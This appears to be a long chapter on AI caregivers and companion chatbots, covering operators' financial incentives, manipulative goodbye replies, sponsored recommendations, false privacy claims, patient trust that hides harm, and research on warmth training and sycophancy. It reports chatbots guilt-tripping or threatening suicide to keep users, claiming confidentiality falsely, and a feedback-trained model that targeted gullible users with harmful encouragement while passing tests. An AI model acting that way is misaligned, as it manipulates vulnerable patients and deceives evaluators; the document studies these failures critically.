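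The way an operator is paid can affect whose interests an AI caregiver serves. Under a flat fee, the operator profits most from customers who renew each month but rarely write, because each reply costs money to compute. An operator that sells advertising or extra messages profits more when customers write often. These incentives can affect care even if nobody at the company wishes patients harm. A product team may compare two versions of a chatbot, keep the one that more people return to, and never find out how many of those people would have been better off if they had stopped using it.

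### Messages at goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 12% and 23% of conversations across three datasets. The longer people had talked, the more likely they were to say goodbye. An operator can therefore use farewells to detect when an involved user is about to leave.

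The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
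| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The first five, all companion apps, averaged 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the character refused to let the user go, for example by grabbing the user's arm.

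The results for Flourish, a wellness app, show that a chatbot can let people leave without pressuring them to stay. They don't show why it does so, because Flourish is also a public benefit corporation and had nothing extra to sell, and any of these differences could explain it. Advertising alone can't account for the differences between apps, since Chai carried ads and, of the five companion apps, had the lowest rate of replies that tried to keep users from leaving. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies planned these replies or the models picked them up in training. A company that didn't plan them can still find them by reading its chatbot's answers to "goodbye".

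In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then sent a farewell. After an ordinary goodbye from Jessie, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. In another version, Jessie replied that there was one more thing to say before they went, much as therapy patients sometimes raise the most important thing while leaving. Participants then stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average.

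The other four tactics also kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye. In another experiment, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The effects were large but the periods were short, and 98 seconds is a small loss on one evening. But a patient who talks to a companion every night might face such a message each time, and the researchers did not test how people respond to repeated use.

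Statistical analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and, when the messages were more aggressive, anger, rather than enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative message. In three-quarters of them, the participant said again that they were leaving, and 43% of participants were polite to the chatbot while trying to leave.

The researchers showed 1,137 people one of Jessie's replies and asked how they would react. Pleading and physical restraint made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" message, which had kept people longest, didn't make them more inclined to do either. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports De Freitas's view that people are bad at detecting this tactic and that regulators may need to decide what is acceptable. His own participants, however, did rate the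 message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they didn't hold it against the company. Competition is therefore unlikely to get rid of this tactic.

### Feeling responsible for a chatbot

One of the chatbot Jessie's pleading replies was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" De Freitas has since proposed that lines like this work by *caregiving-system capture*. Attachment theorists distinguish the system that makes people seek comfort from the system that makes them comfort others in distress. When a chatbot simulates distress, it can engage both systems. A user who leaves then loses a source of comfort and also feels she is abandoning someone who needs her.

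De Freitas suggests that a chatbot's simulated distress could draw people away from their friends and relatives, because they give the chatbot the care they would have given to a person. Older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible, since they have fewer others to look after. Knowing that the distress is simulated may not help much. Karpas recalls the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy released in 1996 with a digital creature inside that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults fed it even though they knew it wasn't alive.

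The experiments with Jessie offer little direct support for this theory. People stayed for 42 seconds after the pleading message, the shortest time of the five tactics, and guilt did not explain any of its effect. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they have just met. De Freitas predicts that people who are more attached to the chatbot will stay longer after such messages, which researchers could test by first having participants talk to it for several weeks.

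Some longer relationships fit his account. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with AI companions as young adults, and 13 also shared parts of their conversations. One man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better, and he began asking what was worrying it. That reply would give a depressed patient a reason to feel bad about recovering.

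Another participant tried to break up with a character on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself. She was frightened even though she knew it wasn't a real person. A third had an AI boyfriend who would block her during arguments. Making up with him quickly used up her free messages, and she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such features *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, which serve the product's interests by exploiting people's impulse to build and tend relationships. They recruited some participants who had posted publicly about their companions, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Nor can the interviews show what the companies intended. Another user had based the suicidal character on a mentally ill man in a book, and a language model can imitate a possessive lover without anyone asking it to, but the operator still decides whether a character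 may threaten suicide to stop someone leaving.

Relatives of patients have particular reason to avoid companion chatbots that simulate distress or appeal to guilt. A woman who looks after a husband with dementia has spent years learning to respond when somebody needs her, and a chatbot that also appears to need her would add to her work. De Freitas would remove these features and keep comforting ones such as steady availability and empathy.

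### Advice with a sponsor

A patient who asks a chatbot what to take for tiredness usually assumes that nobody has paid for the answer. Two recent experiments suggest that she would have trouble noticing a paid recommendation, though neither was about health. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22% of that group noticed any steering.

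Participants whom the chatbot had steered were about as likely as other participants to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. So a patient's satisfaction with a recommendation would be a poor test of whether it was honest.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models help customers book flights, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favor certain airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so developers can evidently influence this behavior, and newer models may do better or worse. In other tests, GPT-5.1 recommended a harmful sponsored service, such as a predatory loan, 71% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, asked to solve a problem it could handle itself, recommended a paid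 service in 31% of trials. In health care, the equivalent would be a chatbot sending an anxious patient to a paid course when it could have taught her the breathing exercise.

Advertising has already reached general assistants. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). In January 2026 the company announced that it would test ads for American users on its free and cheapest plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that advertisers will not see anyone's chats and that ads will not appear near conversations about health or mental health. According to its help pages, OpenAI may still accept health companies as advertisers but keeps their ads away from those conversations too.

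This rule is sensible, but it depends on software recognizing which conversations are about health. A message about anti-rejection tablets is easy to classify. But a widower who writes every evening about what he cooked for dinner may rely on the chatbot just as much, and an ad could appear beside his message.

### What patients think is private

Clinicians keep what patients tell them confidential, with exceptions they explain at the start of treatment. A therapist may have to tell someone if a patient seems likely to kill herself or another person. These exceptions protect people's safety, and a therapist who breaks confidence for other reasons risks legal and professional penalties.

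Some chatbots have promised the same confidentiality without being able to provide it. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* cites investigative reporting in which chatbots from Character.AI and Meta told users that their chats were confidential and alluded to HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The companies' privacy policies allowed them to use the chats for training models, creating products and marketing, and to share them with third parties. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a study of the economics of AI platforms, reports that Meta uses people's interactions with its AI to personalize advertising. In July 2025 Altman acknowledged that the law did not protect the confidentiality of conversations with ChatGPT, and said he would like it to.

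A patient who believes a chatbot's assurance of privacy will probably tell it more, and she can't take that back when she later reads the policy. An accurate policy doesn't excuse the false assurance. If a receptionist told patients that their records were private, and the clinic disclosed only in a basement notice that it sold them, nobody would blame the patients for believing the receptionist.

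Clinics also use patient records to train staff and do research, so an operator that learns from conversations has precedent in medicine. Patients should know about this use and be able to refuse it and still receive care. Complete confidentiality would be wrong, because the operator may need to alert someone if a patient is planning suicide. Before the first conversation, the operator should therefore tell the patient who can read what she writes, what they may use it for, and when they would alert someone. It should also test that the chatbot gives the same answers when she asks.

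### Which conflicts can operators manage?

Human clinicians have financial interests too. A therapist paid by the session earns more from a slow recovery, and a doctor paid a fixed sum per patient can gain by doing too little. No way of paying clinicians removes every such interest. Health systems manage these interests by making fees visible, requiring disclosure and giving regulators power to punish abuse. It would be unfair to demand that chatbot operators have no conflicts of interest when no clinic could meet that standard.

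The reply is good, but it only helps operators who accept similar controls, and disclosure by a chatbot may not work very well. Salvi and colleagues warned some participants that the chatbot would promote certain books and labeled those books "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning.

A notice seems to protect people better when it discloses the chatbot's instructions than when it only identifies the chatbot as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 with a label identifying it as AI, which nearly all of them already knew. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including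 the instruction to hide its aim, the shift was only 6.3 points. An operator with a conflict of interest should therefore tell patients which of the chatbot's instructions serve the operator's interests. But half of the effect remained even with a prominent notice in a single conversation, and a patient who sees the same notice every night may stop reading it.

Operators can manage a conflict of interest if patients can refuse the arrangement without losing their care and an outsider can check that the operator keeps its promises. Subscriptions meet this standard if the price is clear, canceling is easy, and the chatbot occasionally asks whether the patient still needs it. Training on conversations can meet it if the operator asks for permission separately. An insurer could run a chatbot that reminds people to take their tablets, provided that the staff who decide claims can't read the conversations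 and a regulator can read the chatbot's instructions. An employer would do better to pay an outside provider and receive no information about individuals.

Other practices should be prohibited because a notice would not make them acceptable. An AI caregiver should not simulate distress when a patient says goodbye, since the patient gains nothing from it that an honest farewell wouldn't provide. It should not make paid recommendations in a conversation about health, because patients can't easily judge the advice and labels protect them poorly. Companies should not use what patients say about their health to target advertising.

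A ban on manipulative goodbyes should forbid operators from inventing a need or withholding something interesting to prolong a conversation, but it should not forbid every attempt to continue one. If a user's farewell sounds like a suicide note, the chatbot should try to keep her talking until she has reached help.

The strongest objection to restricting advertising is that advertising pays for free access. *Monetizing Intelligence* argues that advertising can make it profitable to serve people who would get nothing useful from a service funded only by subscriptions. These people may include the uninsured, who often turn to chatbots for mental health advice. A company with a general assistant can use ads beside recipes and travel plans to pay for conversations about illness. A companion app for lonely patients has no recipe or travel conversations to place ads in, so under a restriction it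 would have to charge its users or persuade a health service to pay.

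## How can trust in a caregiver hide harm?

Many harmed patients neither complain nor leave, although doing either could pressure an AI caregiver's operator to act responsibly. A patient who is fond of her caregiver has more reasons than most to stay and keep quiet. Human medicine has some well-documented cases of this, including one in which patients defended the doctor who was killing them.

### From harm to complaint

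A complaint can stop a harmful caregiver only if the patient notices the harm, attributes it to the caregiver and reports it, and someone believes her. Suppose the woman with the transplanted kidney halves her anti-rejection tablets because a chatbot agreed that she could. She may feel better at first, since the side effects ease and a transplanted kidney can begin to fail without symptoms. When a blood test shows the damage, she may blame bad luck or the tablets she forgot on a trip before she blames the chatbot she relied on for companionship all winter. If she does suspect the chatbot, she may hesitate to report it because she worries that the company that runs it will change it or take it away. If she reports it anyway, her nephrologist, who has five minutes for her, may assume that she misread the advice.

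Because a complaint has to survive every step, the chances multiply. Here are two invented caregivers:

| | Ordinary caregiver | Much-loved caregiver |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing each step | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Patients harmed | 100 | 200 |
| Patients who notice the harm | 50 | 60 |
| Those who also attribute it to the caregiver | 25 | 18 |
| Those who are also willing to report it | 12.5 | 5.4 |

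The much-loved caregiver harms twice as many patients but prompts fewer than half as many reports, so anyone who ranked the two by complaints would recommend the wrong one. Complaints would still mislead if the chance at each step fell only from 0.5 to 0.4, because 200 harms would then yield 12.8 reports, about as many as the ordinary caregiver's 100 harms. The gap widens further if people are slow to believe bad things about someone they admire.

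A good bond can also help a patient to complain. The man whose therapist told him about her sick mother was able to tell her, when she asked, how the news had affected him, but he told nobody else. Trust may make patients more willing to raise a complaint with their caregiver but less willing to take it to anyone else, which is fine as long as the caregiver wants to put things right.

### Harold Shipman

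Harold Shipman was a general practitioner in Hyde, near Manchester, and many people there thought he was "the best doctor in Hyde". In 2000 a jury convicted him of murdering 15 of his patients. The Shipman Inquiry's *First Report* (2002) concluded that he had killed 215 patients between 1975 and 1998, usually by injecting an opiate. His typical victim was an elderly woman who lived alone. By 2005 the inquiry's estimate had risen to about 250, according to the National Archives.

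Shipman's victims could not complain, so it was up to their relatives to notice that something was wrong. Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry, found that people respected him so much that very few relatives felt any real unease about the deaths. Those who had suspicions felt unable to report them. Even after news of the police investigation broke, many patients sent him messages of support and refused to consider that the allegations might be true.

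Shipman escaped detection partly because he was esteemed, but also because he certified the causes of nearly all these deaths himself and persuaded families that a post-mortem was unnecessary. A second and a third doctor had to approve each cremation, but their checks did not stop him. Another doctor, Linda Reynolds, took her concerns to the coroner in March 1998, but nothing came of it. Smith doubted that anyone would have caught Shipman if he had not clumsily forged a patient's will.

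A comparison of death rates could have exposed Shipman much earlier. Richard Baker, a professor of health care quality, compared deaths among Shipman's patients with those among the patients of similar local doctors and estimated 236 excess deaths (95% confidence interval 198 to 277). The times of death were also unusual. About 80% of the killings for which the inquiry established a time took place between noon and six in the afternoon, compared with about 25% of deaths among the other doctors' patients.

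Such figures can also raise false alarms. Baker found 61 more deaths than expected among Shipman's patients in nursing homes and other institutions, but Smith found that he had killed only three people there. For several years he had taken on nearly all the new residents of one home, so more deaths among his patients were to be expected. Smith inferred that the presence of staff had largely protected residents from him. Investigators can use statistics to decide where to look, but they still need evidence from people who were there.

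### Recognizing misconduct late

Patients who have been sexually abused by a doctor or therapist can usually speak for themselves, but they often take a long time to recognize what happened. The gradual progression that worries supervisors is also hard for the patient to notice. *The Ethics of Care Under Threat* (Arantes, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) explains that it usually starts with an unnecessary touch or a suggestive remark, which a patient can put down to thoroughness or a bad joke. By the time she is sure, she may feel ashamed. She may also fear being asked why she didn't notice sooner, according to the review *Sexual violence perpetrated by health professionals*.

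Other patients are aware of the sexual contact but see it as a love affair. Clemens, Brähler and Fegert (2021), in *#patientstoo*, surveyed 2,503 people in Germany, where it is illegal for health professionals to have sexual contact with a patient during treatment. Twenty-seven people had had such contact as adults, and about half of them said they had consented. The survey did not ask whether they had known the professional before treatment began, so some may have. *Constructions of therapist-client sex* (2005) suggests that seeing the relationship as a romance can protect a client from experiencing it as abuse, but only for a time. The 23 women interviewed for *Women sexually victimized in psychotherapy speak out* recalled feeling helpless and dependent, but also chosen. Feeling chosen leaves a woman with little wish to find out whether the therapist has had sexual contact with other clients.

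Few of these cases reach the authorities. Clemens and colleagues estimate that two million people in Germany have experienced sexual misconduct by health professionals, including harassment and needless examinations, while crime statistics show fewer than 600 cases a year. The estimate covers whole lifetimes and includes conduct that may not be criminal, but 600 cases a year for fifty years would total only 30,000. In the Brazilian state that Arantes and colleagues studied, the medical council itself opened 22 of 37 cases, and patients and relatives brought the other 15.

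### Thirty-eight reports and no investigation

The psychiatrist William Kerr worked in North Yorkshire from 1965 until he retired in 1988. At least 67 former patients have accused him of sexualized behavior, and 38 of them told the Kerr/Haslam Inquiry (2005) that they had disclosed it to health service staff before he retired. None of those disclosures led to an investigation. The inquiry did not rule on whether each allegation was true, but in 2000 a court found that Kerr had indecently assaulted one patient.

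If these accounts are accurate, more than half of the 67 noticed the harm, blamed Kerr and reported him, but the people they told did nothing. The share of all harmed patients who spoke up was probably lower, because the 67 don't include patients who have never told anyone.

Patients who stayed silent gave many reasons. Some saw the doctor as the only person who could help them and thought they would be lost if he stopped treating them. Some felt flattered, and a few did not want to disgrace him or hurt his family. But many were afraid. One said Kerr had threatened to have her children taken away, and another said he had talked of putting her in hospital. Fear probably kept at least as many patients quiet as fondness did. An AI caregiver can't lock anyone up, so its users have less reason to be afraid of it, but they may still worry about losing it.

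Most disclosures went to family doctors, who did not pass them on. One family doctor did believe his patient, and in 1979 he raised the matter with another consultant, Michael Haslam. Haslam took it no further, and was later convicted of indecently assaulting his own patients. A deputy ward sister, Linda Bigwood, pressed managers about Kerr for almost five years, and her career suffered for it. By the patients' accounts, they had raised about thirty concerns before 1983, but these were scattered among different surgeries and wards, and would have been much harder to dismiss if someone had seen them all together.

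### A pleasant manner and malpractice claims

A doctor's manner may also affect whether patients sue. For *Physician-patient communication* (1997), Wendy Levinson and her colleagues recorded ten routine visits with each of 124 American doctors, some of whom had faced at least two malpractice claims and the rest none. Among the 59 primary care doctors, those without claims more often laughed, joked, and told patients what to expect, and they tended to ask more often for patients' opinions. Their visits averaged 18.3 minutes, compared with 15.0 for the doctors with claims.

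Levinson found no such differences among the 65 surgeons. UChicago Medicine's *Communication skills diminish malpractice risk* suggests that patients may not expect the same compassion from surgeons. But in *Surgeons' tone of voice* (2002), Nalini Ambady and her colleagues did find a link, using much shorter recordings. Raters who did not know the surgeons' histories judged ten-second clips of them talking to patients. Surgeons who sounded more dominant were more likely to have faced claims. The odds ratio was 2.74, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.16 to 6.43, so the link may be slight or very strong.

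These results have an innocent explanation. A doctor who checks that patients have understood her may make fewer mistakes, and a surgeon may sound harsher because he has been sued. However, a trade article with almost the same title as Levinson's study, *Physician-Patient Communication* (1997), reports that measurable differences in quality of care did not explain which doctors patients sued, and that only 2% of hospital patients injured by negligence sue. With so few injured patients suing, a doctor's clean record may reflect her charm as much as her skill.

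### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. The survey asked how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and how they rated their care overall. Fenton and colleagues tracked deaths among 36,428 of these people for an average of 3.9 years. After adjusting for health, income, insurance and earlier use of care, they found that the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). The most satisfied also spent about 9% more on health care in the following year and were more likely to be admitted to hospital.

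One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. Another is that very sick people rely on their doctors and are grateful to them. Fenton and colleagues tested the second explanation by leaving out people who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases, and the excess risk grew to 44%.

In *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, Hays (2015) questions the link between higher patient satisfaction and death. He thinks the survey missed differences in how ill people were, and that the effect is implausibly large. Satisfaction also changes. More than half of the people in the most satisfied quarter reported worse experiences a year later, yet more than half of the deaths came over two years after the survey. Hays also describes a reanalysis by Xu and colleagues, which found a statistically significant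 link only for deaths that good care could not have prevented, such as those from advanced cancer.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The excess risk was 26% for deaths that care could not have prevented and 23% for preventable deaths, and only about 270 deaths were preventable, too few to distinguish 23% from zero. Xu and colleagues' other findings are stronger evidence. People in the top quarter in both years had a risk only 9% higher than people in the bottom quarter in both, a difference that chance could easily produce. The only survey question that predicted death on its own was whether doctors always spent enough time with the patient, and doctors have good reason to spend longer with people who are dying.

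By contrast, Glickman and colleagues reported in 2010 that American hospitals with more satisfied heart attack patients followed treatment guidelines more closely and had lower death rates among them. Both results can be true because a well-run ward may both please its patients and keep them alive, while an individual's rating depends more on her illness and on whether she got what she asked for. Fenton's study therefore doesn't show that pleasing patients causes deaths. But its most satisfied patients did not live longer than the least satisfied, so a high rating is poor evidence that a patient's care is safe.

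### What ratings can't show about an AI caregiver

Operators can easily count ratings, renewals and complaints, but good figures for all three would not show that an AI caregiver is safe. Average ratings hide rare but serious harm even when users feel no attachment to the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000. If she gives it one star and the others give it 4.8 on average, the overall average is 4.796. She may never give that one star, because she is in hospital or because she already rated the conversation on the night it comforted her.

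Retention is even harder to interpret. People may renew because they want the AI more even as they like it less, like some participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial, or because they have stopped seeing the friends who might have suggested leaving. An operator that looked only at renewals would count all of these people as successes.

Complaints about an AI caregiver face another difficulty besides the steps described above. A user who tells the chatbot that its advice made her ill may feel that she has complained, although nobody at the company has heard her. A sycophantic chatbot will apologize nicely, and she may forgive it and write to no one else. Fewer complaints after an update could therefore mean that the new version does less harm or that people like it more. Operators should still investigate a sudden rise in complaints, because users' fondness for the chatbot is unlikely to have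 caused it.

### Evidence that does not depend on the patient

Clinical staff who are independent of the product team could read a large sample of conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing any. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. They could improve their chances by also choosing conversations where harm is more likely, such as those about stopping a medicine, or those of people who wrote every night for months and then stopped. They should read some users' conversations from beginning to end, since each one may look harmless on its own. Their findings would also show how much harm goes unreported. If they found 50 harmed users and only one had complained, the operator would know that it could not rely on complaints to measure harm.

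Tracking clinical outcomes comes closest to what Baker did. A hospital that uses an AI agent to call patients after discharge can check whether they return to hospital more often, collect their prescriptions and keep their appointments. It needs a fair comparison, because sicker patients may talk to the agent more, which would make the agent look harmful even if it wasn't. The same bias might explain why satisfied patients were more likely to die in Fenton's data. Introducing the agent on some wards before others, in random order, would largely solve this problem. The maker of a companion app has no medical records, so it would have to ask users for permission to link their data, or pay for a separate trial.

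Relatives, nurses and pharmacists may notice unopened letters or uncollected tablets while the patient feels well cared for. An operator should let them report a concern without using the patient's login or learning what she has written. Shipman's case is a warning that relatives who share the patient's admiration will miss the same things she does. Kerr's case suggests that all the reports should go into one file that someone outside the company has to read.

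Independent testers can pose as patients and try to get dangerous advice. They have no affection for the chatbot and nothing to lose if the operator withdraws it. A single conversation from a new account is a weak test because the patients most at risk have been writing for months. Testers should keep some accounts going for weeks with memory switched on, and mention a halved dose only once the chatbot has a long history of conversations with them. Testers will still find only the dangers they think of, so real conversations should be read as well.

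### Written records and repeated faults

Kerr's patients had only their word against a consultant's. The Brazilian tribunal acquitted 21 of 37 doctors and dismissed many cases for lack of evidence, since such encounters rarely have witnesses. But conversations with an AI caregiver normally leave a written record. A patient can show her doctor exactly what the chatbot told her about her tablets, which makes her much easier to believe.

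But the operator usually holds that record and may have the most to lose if others read it. Shipman also controlled his patients' records. He backdated entries to make a death look natural, and the police found out by examining the surgery's computer. Regulators could require operators to store conversations in a form that nobody can alter without detection, keep them for a fixed period, and open them to outside investigators after a serious complaint. Operators should tell patients how their conversations will be stored and who may read them before patients start using the system.

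A chatbot can also repeat one mistake far more often than any doctor. If an AI caregiver has ten million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000, it does so 100 times a day. Even if the advice did harm every time, a 0.3 chance at each of the first three steps would mean that the operator received only about three reports a day. Each might look like one person's misunderstanding. But an operator that takes one report seriously can search its records for the 97 or so unreported cases, warn those patients, and correct the fault for everyone.

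## How can a warm relationship make an AI system's conduct worse?

A patient who trusts her AI caregiver may miss or forgive bad advice, but the relationship can also make bad advice more likely. Training a model to be warm may make it less likely to contradict people, and rewarding it for users' approval may teach it to flatter those who are easiest to please. When a conversation runs for weeks and nobody else sees it, a patient and a chatbot may also confirm each other's mistakes.

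### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made warmer versions of five language models from 2024, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound more empathetic, informal and validating, while keeping the facts the same. They then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called *supervised fine-tuning*. Human raters found the new versions warmer.

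The researchers asked the original and warm versions the same questions. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026), most models will answer that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and explain how it could help.

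Ibrahim and colleagues then added to each question a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, a mistaken belief or an attitude toward the model.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm version (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
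| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no clear difference by themselves. The paper's abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since the averages are mostly lower. But even the averages are worrying for an AI caregiver, whose users are often sad and sometimes wrong about their illness. If the woman with the transplanted kidney writes that she is miserable and thinks half a dose would be enough, her message combines sadness and a false belief, the two things the warm versions handled worst.

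The warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest model did somewhat worse on broad knowledge. A company that made its chatbot friendlier and checked only these results would probably miss the problem.

### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and they consistently made fewer errors than the warm versions. The warm versions also wrote shorter replies than the originals, but adjusting for length reduced their average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

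Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, thought the experiment needed a neutral comparison as well as a cold one. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations of the same kind, once with the replies rewritten to be warm and once with ChatGPT's original replies. Both versions became less reliable. Llama's score on questions about common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of training. On multiple-choice medical questions, the warm and neutral versions of each model scored within one point of each other. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short, exam-like questions.

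These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They also used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran their cold comparison only on larger models. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any extra training, while in larger models warmth itself seems to do some damage. The cold comparison may exaggerate that damage, though, because cold training improved one of the models.

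Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set that resembled the tests. Warm training on it did little harm to most factual and medical scores, but the three models' honesty scores fell by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. For all three models, versions trained on the same questions with a tone suited to each subject were more honest than the warm versions. So warmth may do less damage to what a model knows than to how consistently it says so under pressure, and a patient with a dangerous plan needs that consistency.

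Other experiments also suggest that warmth and sycophancy are linked in many models. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), adjusting a model's internal activations to make it less sycophantic also made it less warm. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that 9 of 13 models were more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters. However, models were often less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none, so giving a chatbot a personality does not necessarily make it more sycophantic.

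### Training on users' approval

Developers also train models by *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the model learns to do whatever gets a thumbs-up.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users simulated by a language model. In therapy-style chats, these users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved if the chatbot encouraged it. The chatbot almost always gave them sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them to give in.

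Most real patients would not reward such advice, so the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% of users did, and described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot therapist. The model learned to recognize them from clues in their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else proper advice. A tester who posed as a confident, independent patient would have found nothing wrong with it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either.

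The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples of safe behavior, up to three-quarters of the training data, but the chatbot kept encouraging harm in the therapy chats and improved only on safety tests. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in a booking task it led the chatbot to switch from lying that a failed booking had gone through to the subtler tactic of talking customers out of the trip.

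The researchers used small models and chose situations in which users approved of things that were bad for them, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in commercial products. It does show that training can produce a chatbot that exploits dependent users even if the company doesn't intend it.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it soon had to withdraw. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Some expert testers said before the launch that the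 model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the scores looked good and the users who tried it liked it.

Training on people's preferences between answers probably isn't the main source of sycophancy in every model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Fine-tuning alone raised scores by 27 to 35 points on a test of what the researchers call social sycophancy, such as validating users' feelings and avoiding direct guidance. Part of that rise may be ordinary kindness, since the test counts emotional validation as sycophancy.

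*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how preference training can still make a model more sycophantic. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer agreeable ones, the learned reward reflects that bias and further training amplifies it. Yang and colleagues' results don't rule this out, particularly for an operator that trains on its own users' ratings, as OpenAI did. But they do mean that dropping user ratings from training won't fix a model that learned to flatter from its example conversations.

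Developers have changed some of their practices since 2025. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block a release for poor behavior even when users like the model. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, then used the results in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. More than a quarter of the conversations were about health and wellness. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that 9% of the guidance conversations included sycophantic behavior. The share was 25% for conversations about relationships, in which Claude normally gets only one side of the story, and 38% for those about spirituality.

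### What a long conversation adds

A person who feels understood by a chatbot tells it more, which gives it more to agree with. If it agrees, she may feel even more understood and confide less in people who might object. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that his doctors are hiding a cure from him, and he treats each agreement from a chatbot as new evidence that doubles the odds. After five agreements he is 78% sure (odds of 32 to 9), and after ten he is 99% sure.

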